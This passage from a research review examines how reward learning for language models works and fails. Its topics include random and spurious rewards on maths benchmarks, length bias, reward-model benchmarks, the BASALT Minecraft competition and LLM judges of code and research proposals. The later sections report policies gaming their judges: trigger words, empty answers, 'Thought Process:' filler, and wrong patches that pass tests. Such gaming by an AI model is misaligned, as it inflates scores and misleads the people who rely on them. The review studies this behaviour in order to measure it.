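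In one surveyed experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, so *J*, which is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, was 0.2. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards had no errors. If a coin flip decides the reward, both error rates are one half and *J* is 0, and the theory predicts that the model will drift with no preferred direction.

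Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping is why random rewards push the model in a consistent direction. GRPO can update the model several times on the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those updates move each token's probability. With the usual setting, rewards stop raising a probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and penalties stop lowering it once it has fallen by more than 20%, but either can still move it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can affect it and random rewards raise it on average. The model then does more of whatever it already did most, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included writing code.

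When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, coin-flip rewards no longer produced a reliable gain in 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. They made clipping their main explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Training without it often improved the score, and training with it sometimes made the score worse. They also calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

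That last comparison is weak evidence. Random pushes mostly cancel, so after *n* updates they add up to about √*n* times a single push, while small pushes in one direction add up to *n* times a single push. If the ratio were exactly 17, the consistent pushes would catch up after about 300 updates (17² = 289), which is roughly how long Shao and colleagues trained. Both groups also saw some runs improve without clipping, which is stronger evidence, so clipping doesn't appear to be necessary, though it may well help.

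### Test questions in the pretraining text

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

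A further experiment used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each with five or ten steps of calculation. It used 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance, as the theory of noisy rewards predicts for a negative *J*.

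However, the correct and random rewards in this experiment differed in more than correctness. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for coming close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one (the full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). An answer of 9.5 when the correct one is 10 earns 0.725. The random reward was still a coin flip worth 0 or 1, so the correct reward had the advantage of giving a dense progress signal as well as being right. The problems were both new to the model and hard for it, so the result can't separate the effects of memory and difficulty.

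Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. Llama assigned lower probability to both. The researchers traced the change in Qwen to a few middle layers. They could raise or lower its score on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

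This is good evidence that memory plays a part, but it may overstate how large a part. Yan and colleagues counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but some probably improved because the model changed its format or wrote more code. On LiveMathBench, where memory shouldn't help, they found a small gain on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. They attribute it to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

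### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that a model benefits from random rewards if it is strong relative to the problems it trains on. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with coin-flip rewards and no clipping. Training then became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. On harder competition problems, the distilled Llama and a larger Qwen model made clear progress, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not.

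These results show that the effect isn't limited to the Qwen-Math models. They don't rule out memorization as the cause, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. But a smaller Qwen-Math model that may also have been trained on it didn't improve in their tests, so prior training on the questions doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

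Their mathematical account doesn't explain why strong models improve when rewards are coin flips. Suppose *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the right answers' rewards add up to *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* more than they would if each received the group's average reward. With coin flips, Chen and colleagues calculate that the expected loss from mistaken rewards is also *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. In a group of 16, both figures are 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14. The loss therefore cancels the useful signal on average. The random variation around that average is smaller when most answers are correct, which helps explain why strong models train more smoothly.

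### Identical responses, different gains

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated school-style maths problems, and the researchers assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

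| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before, % | Average gain, points | Best final score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. The number of correct answers rewarded by coin flip was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference. The average gains are much more informative than the best scores, because choosing the best of 16 runs requires the answer key, which brings back the information that the random rewards were supposed to exclude.

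Mao and colleagues call the property that differs between the checkpoints reachability, the highest score that a model can be expected to reach from its current state with a given kind of training, set of information and budget. They found that an early checkpoint hardly improved with any reward. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. After the extra 5 billion tokens, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of eight runs did very well. Random rewards did not help consistently in this later period, though. Across twelve of its checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

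Another test replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. In some runs with random rewards, scores on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the instruction was removed too, no run exceeded 23%. Training could therefore raise scores substantially without solvable problems or correct rewards, as long as the prompt indicated the kind of task.

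Freshly generated problems can't be in the pretraining text, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. The later checkpoint may still have benefited from similar problems in its extra text. Reachability describes how much a model can gain but not what changes inside it, and Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only be learning to write out its answers more reliably.

The explanations seem to apply to different parts of the effect. Memorised questions probably account for much of Qwen's unusually large gain on MATH-500, and a poor prompt or template for some of the rest. Clipping can push a model towards its existing habits, which helps if those habits are good. Strength and reachability both describe how good those habits are. Clay and colleagues add that random rewards can improve a model trained on a narrow set of maths prompts, but on a broad mix of prompts they make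 its answers more random and the model less capable. The result of a trivial-reward control on a language task therefore applies only to the model, prompts and test used.

### Length as a nearly trivial reward

In preference training, people often prefer longer answers, sometimes because they contain more and sometimes because they look more thorough. Suppose labellers choose an answer that is 100 words longer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns nothing else. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the extra words a reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reward grows steadily with length, training will keep making answers longer. An answer that is 500 words longer gets about 2.0 more reward, for a predicted preference of 88%, even if nobody ever compared answers that different in length.

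*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) tests how much of the benefit of preference training comes from answer length. On three public preference datasets, longer answers tended to get higher learned rewards, and much of the increase in reward during training came from models writing more. Training models on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model achieved with learned rewards.

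Length isn't strictly a trivial reward, because it contains some information about what people like, but it is a useful control that takes one line of code and no labels. If a learned reward does no better, the model has learned little from the labels beyond a preference for length. The result also depends on the judges, which in this study were other language models. Judges that favour long answers will score both methods as improvements, even if readers may not notice the difference. Since this 2023 study, researchers have tried to remove the bias, as in the 2026 work on reward models that ignore length. A length-only control would show how well such corrections work on a particular dataset.

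### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Training a language model just to evaluate its reward is expensive, so researchers usually count how often the reward model scores the better answer higher in a fixed set of pairs. RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after preference training. A correlation within a small group of similar models can easily change, but this one at least gives no reason to choose the model with the highest score.

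*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and whether an answer stays on topic. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A sixth category uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model prefers all of them to the wrong ones without strongly favouring any one of them.

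Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that is right in 90% of pairs would pick the best of four only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its three comparisons were independent. The best model scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

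The scores predicted some uses better than others. They correlated strongly with results from best-of-*N* sampling, which is very close to what the benchmark tests: a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues describe the benchmark as a helpful signal but warn against simply choosing the reward model with the highest score. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A single score for each reward model can't show this, because it doesn't account for which policy the reward model will train.

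Reinforcement learning also puts different demands on a reward model than a benchmark does. Suppose the model badly overrates one wrong answer in 1,000. If a benchmark asks it to pick the one correct answer out of four, about 0.3% of questions will include an overrated answer, which hardly affects the score. Chen and colleagues' training runs sampled 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step, or 2,048 answers. If half of them were wrong, about one per step would be overrated, and training would make similar answers more common.

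The answers also change as the policy improves. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a checker with no answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A benchmark made from the weaker model's answers would not have revealed the drop to 17%. The robot-arm rewards of Tien and colleagues failed in a similar way, predicting preferences well but training bad policies.

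## What this means for open-ended tasks

An open-ended task has many acceptable outcomes and no agreed formula for scoring them. Designing a garden is one example, and deciding which experiment to run next is another. Reward learning is meant for such tasks, but the results so far suggest a simple argument that it will fail on them:

1. Reward learning succeeds on the standard testbeds because of properties such as telling episode endings, dense progress signals and legible goals.
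2. Open-ended tasks lack those properties.
3. A method that succeeds because of a property fails where the property is missing.
4. The success will therefore not carry over.

Testbed success doesn't always depend on these properties. GAIL, for example, matched the Hopper expert even without telling episode endings.

Open-ended tasks also differ in which properties they lack:

| Property | Building a house in Minecraft | Adding a feature to a large program | Choosing between research proposals |
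|---|---|---|---|
| Ending reveals the goal | no, the agent decides when to stop | no | no |
| Frequent signs of progress | no score, but the walls go up | some, as tests start to pass | none |
| Short horizon | no, thousands of steps | no, hours or days of work | one choice, but its results may take months |
| Legible goal | mostly | partly | hardly |

When a task lacks a helpful property, something else may replace it, so the weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the method must fail. For example, a language model gets no sign of progress while it writes an answer, but it has already been trained on a vast number of good ones. A reviewer who can't judge a program by reading it may be able to run it instead.

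Without that assumption, we can conclude only that a score is poor evidence about open-ended tasks, where the environment supplies nothing, if the environment supplied part of that score. The score isn't evidence that the method fails on open-ended tasks either, and only testing the method on them can settle whether it does.

### Four Minecraft tasks described in words

The most direct test is BASALT, the Minecraft competition that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2021. They distrusted Atari and MuJoCo because an agent trained on curiosity or a constant reward can earn a good part of the score there. The designers built each of those environments around one goal, so behaviour that suits the environment tends to suit the goal. People play Minecraft for many different purposes, so an agent can't infer the organisers' goal from the world alone.

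The organisers described four tasks in plain English and supplied no reward function:

- Find a cave.
- Make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build a pen next to a village house and lure a pair of animals into it.
- Build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

To score the entries, human raters watched videos of two agents in the same world and picked the one that did the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, turned these choices into scores. The test worlds came from the same generator as the training worlds but were new to the agents.

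BASALT's tasks are longer than those in the usual testbeds. In the human demonstrations, building a house took 391 seconds on average, or about 7,800 steps. But BASALT still has two of the properties that make reward learning look easier. Its goals are fairly easy to recognise, since anyone can spot a waterfall in a video even if they disagree about how scenic it is. About 95% of the demonstrations also succeeded, so an agent that stayed close to them would have been copying competent play.

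*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the competition's results. Ten teams entered all four tasks. A score of 0 is about average for the entries on a given task.

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Behavioural cloning (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
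| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won with a program that steps through a series of subtasks. The program uses an image classifier, trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures, to detect whether the agent is looking at a cave, an animal, water or something else. The team trained the navigation policy on the demonstrations and wrote the other subtasks by hand. In the cave task, for example, the agent ends the episode as soon as the classifier detects with high confidence that the agent is inside a cave. KAIROS came first only because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, against 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL.

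Obsidian used little hand-written knowledge. It applied one form of inverse reinforcement learning to all four tasks and learned only from the demonstrations. The organisers think a second round of judging could have changed the order of the top three, so hand-written rules had no clear advantage that year.

NotYourRL's experience is the most informative about learned rewards. The team combined demonstrations with preference learning, as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari. It had no time to collect human judgements, so it labelled clips by rule, preferring human play to the agent's play, the agent's play to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the reward model and submitted a policy trained only by imitation.

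The labels probably explain much of this failure. A network can predict them from how a human player moves and how late in the episode a clip comes. The reward it learns then partly measures progress through the episode, as the rewards learned by T-REX may have done. Such a reward can train a good Breakout player, but it contains almost no information about what makes a good animal pen.

None of the top teams used human feedback during training, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. The competition was therefore a better test of ways to build a Minecraft agent than of preference learning. The best entries succeeded far less often than people do even at finding a cave, which the organisers had meant to be the easiest task.

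Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, compare the leading entries from 2022 with two human experts, who were also authors of the paper.

| Player | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | | 2.17 |
| GoUp | follows a sequence of subtasks that people wrote, and uses image recognition to find the goal | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | finds the most similar moment in the demonstrations and copies the player's actions | 0.13 |
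| Behavioural cloning | copies the demonstrations | −0.32 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

Shah and colleagues had expected that good performance would require better ways of learning from feedback. Entries with hand-written structure came first in both years, which counts against that expectation. But GoUp still scored 1.4 points below the weaker of the two humans, so the hand-written rules didn't come close to solving the tasks either.

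These low scores don't prove that reward learning fails without hints, because controlling a Minecraft character from the screen is difficult whatever the goal. Researchers can't separate this difficulty from the difficulty of learning the goal, since BASALT has no true reward to train a second agent on. The agents are also several years old, so the gap between them and human players is a poor guide to what current models could do.

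### Work that passes its tests

An automatic check that only looked for a waterfall would have made GoUp seem better than it was. Milani and colleagues had raters answer specific questions about each video, and the answers show that GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players'. It did worse on everything else, including choosing a good location and taking a good picture.

Software has the same problem on a larger scale, because automatic tests both grade coding agents and reward them during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with human review in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers considered none of it ready to merge. The code often worked but had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or messy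 formatting.

Models have improved enormously since then, so that agent's score no longer matters much, but a high benchmark score still doesn't mean that a model's work meets human standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

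Tests can also accept code that doesn't work. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. On a set of simpler programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's answers that a fuller set of tests rejected, though only about half of those were wrong on inspection.

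Faulty tests can make training look more successful than it is without making the policy worse. In one experiment in the survey, tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The problem didn't spread over 800 training steps, apparently because the model never learned to write wrong programs that would pass.

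### When training finds the judge's mistakes

Many open-ended tasks have no tests, so researchers use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria to check). They then train the policy on the judge's score, which serves as the learned reward.

Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the most harmful errors are the ones the model being trained can learn to trigger. In one experiment, researchers altered a correct checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with the correct checker was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one trained with the faulty checker. When the fault instead rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because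 the model gained too little from it to learn to exploit it.

The damage depends on how often the model produces the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earns. Suppose a trigger always earns the full reward of 1. Using it raises the average reward per answer by 0.1 if the model's ordinary answers are right 90% of the time, and by 0.9 if they are right 10% of the time. Agents usually succeed less often on open-ended tasks, so a fault that did little harm on an easy benchmark could do much more there.

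A judge can have faults that nobody planted. One judge scored phrases that announce reasoning too highly, and after training, 94% of the policy's answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

People would spot an empty answer immediately, but rubric mistakes can be harder to notice. In a medical task, researchers examined the criteria that the judge began to mark as met during training. The share it marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but showed no such rise with a strong one. Yet when other judges compared the answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had satisfied the rubric, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good, which a better judge can't fix.

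Adding more language model judges helps less than it might seem because they tend to make the same mistakes. If nine independent judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 98% of the time, but one study in the survey estimates that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.

In one study, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to grade the experiment. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark this way. A separate grader can't detect this failure if it shares a weakness with the reward.

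Some defences work, at least partly. In one set of experiments, researchers searched for words that fooled each judge and trained it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false approvals had caused, but a new search still found words that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. In another study, an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.

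Of the survey's 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and none of the training studies covers judges of long agent tasks. We therefore don't know how often large models exploit their judges on open-ended work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives anecdotal evidence that they do in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

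### Judging research proposals

Some parts of research have a clear score and others don't. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure had a measure, so the agents could try an idea, see the result and try again.

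No such measure exists for whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge this from written proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

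Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised the figure to 68%, and it reached 77% for the final 92 pairs. The benchmark therefore covers the clearest cases, and researchers would presumably agree less often on ordinary proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, which may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score within about five points of 50%, but Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average.

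Fable 5 doesn't seem to have been simply guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, even though they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on these 18 pairs.

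A policy trained on such a judge could exploit this mistake by learning to write proposals that follow the question closely, whether or not the research was worth doing.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another 60 discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A real funding decision would take longer, and a model that could search the literature might do better too.

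Newer models haven't closed the gap yet. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, and two newer models scored near chance while a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

Models do better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) pairs experiments from published papers with versions that have one flaw added to the method. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. A human check suggests that about 14% of the pairs are faulty, which may account for some of the apparent errors. But the models' choices depended heavily on the order of the two versions, and the models tended to favour flawed designs that looked specific or conventional, which are both qualities a policy could learn to imitate.

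Another approach is to ask models for ideas and compare these with what researchers went on to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. The proposals matched the broad directions of papers published in 2026 but matched their concrete approaches much less closely. This measures how well a model predicts what a research community will do, which isn't quite the same as having good ideas, because a community can overlook a good idea for years.

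### The case for optimism

Preference training has already moved to open-ended tasks once, from games and simulated robots to chat assistants. Shah and colleagues point to an early success from 2020, a system that used human summaries and comparisons to learn to summarise articles. It succeeded even though what belongs in a summary depends on the article and nobody has a formula for it, so the pessimistic argument would have been wrong about summaries if someone had made it in 2017.

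Summaries and chat answers have several of the properties that help reward learning. Each is a single step, a person can read it in a minute or two, and training stays close to a model that already writes well. Reward learning's success on these tasks is good evidence about other short tasks that people can judge, but much weaker evidence about a month-long research project.

A better reason for optimism is how much information pretrained models contain about what people want. A reward network that starts from random weights has to learn from a few thousand comparisons both what a waterfall looks like and which waterfalls people find scenic. A pretrained model was trained on many descriptions of waterfalls and scenery, so the comparisons only have to identify which of its learned concepts matter for the task. That should reduce the number of labels needed and help in situations the labels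 don't cover. The *TASTE* results show the limits of this, since models trained on a great deal of research still judged proposals by how closely they followed the question.

Agents are also improving quickly, even on tasks that are hard to score, according to METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of software task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research tasks that do have scores, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the benchmark's expert baseline.

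The same METR study also found clear weaknesses in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are consistent with rapid improvement, because a model can improve quickly at something and still be bad at it.

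Better judges could turn this progress into better rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy they trained, while those at 81% or below made it worse. These thresholds surely vary between tasks, and the kind of mistakes a judge makes matters more than the number. Still, 60% on research proposals is far below 92%, and the best judge of difficult computer-use tasks in *AgentHorizon* was about 81% accurate.

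### Testing the policy or the reward

Most of the optimistic evidence concerns policies. If a model finishes a 27-hour programming task, its training worked. But that training may have combined learned rewards with pretraining, automatic tests and demonstrations, and we can't tell from the model's score how much each contributed.

| Evidence | What the researchers graded | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
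| BASALT rankings | videos of the agent | the policy |
| NotYourRL's reward model | its predictions, then the agent trained on it | the learned reward |
| METR's software tasks, Hong, *TasteVal* | finished work | the policy |
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | measured failures in other models | the policy |
| Judges and rubrics in training | the policy trained on their scores | the learned reward |
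| *TASTE*, *Tampered ML* | choices between proposals | a judge that could serve as a reward |

Studies that test a learned reward directly have less encouraging results than those that test only policies, but they also use smaller models and a narrower set of tasks. NotYourRL used makeshift labels, and many of the studies of faulty judges were designed to find failures. The two proposal benchmarks stop before any training, so they don't show whether a policy would find the judge's weaknesses. In one surveyed experiment, researchers built eight biases into a judge, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps.
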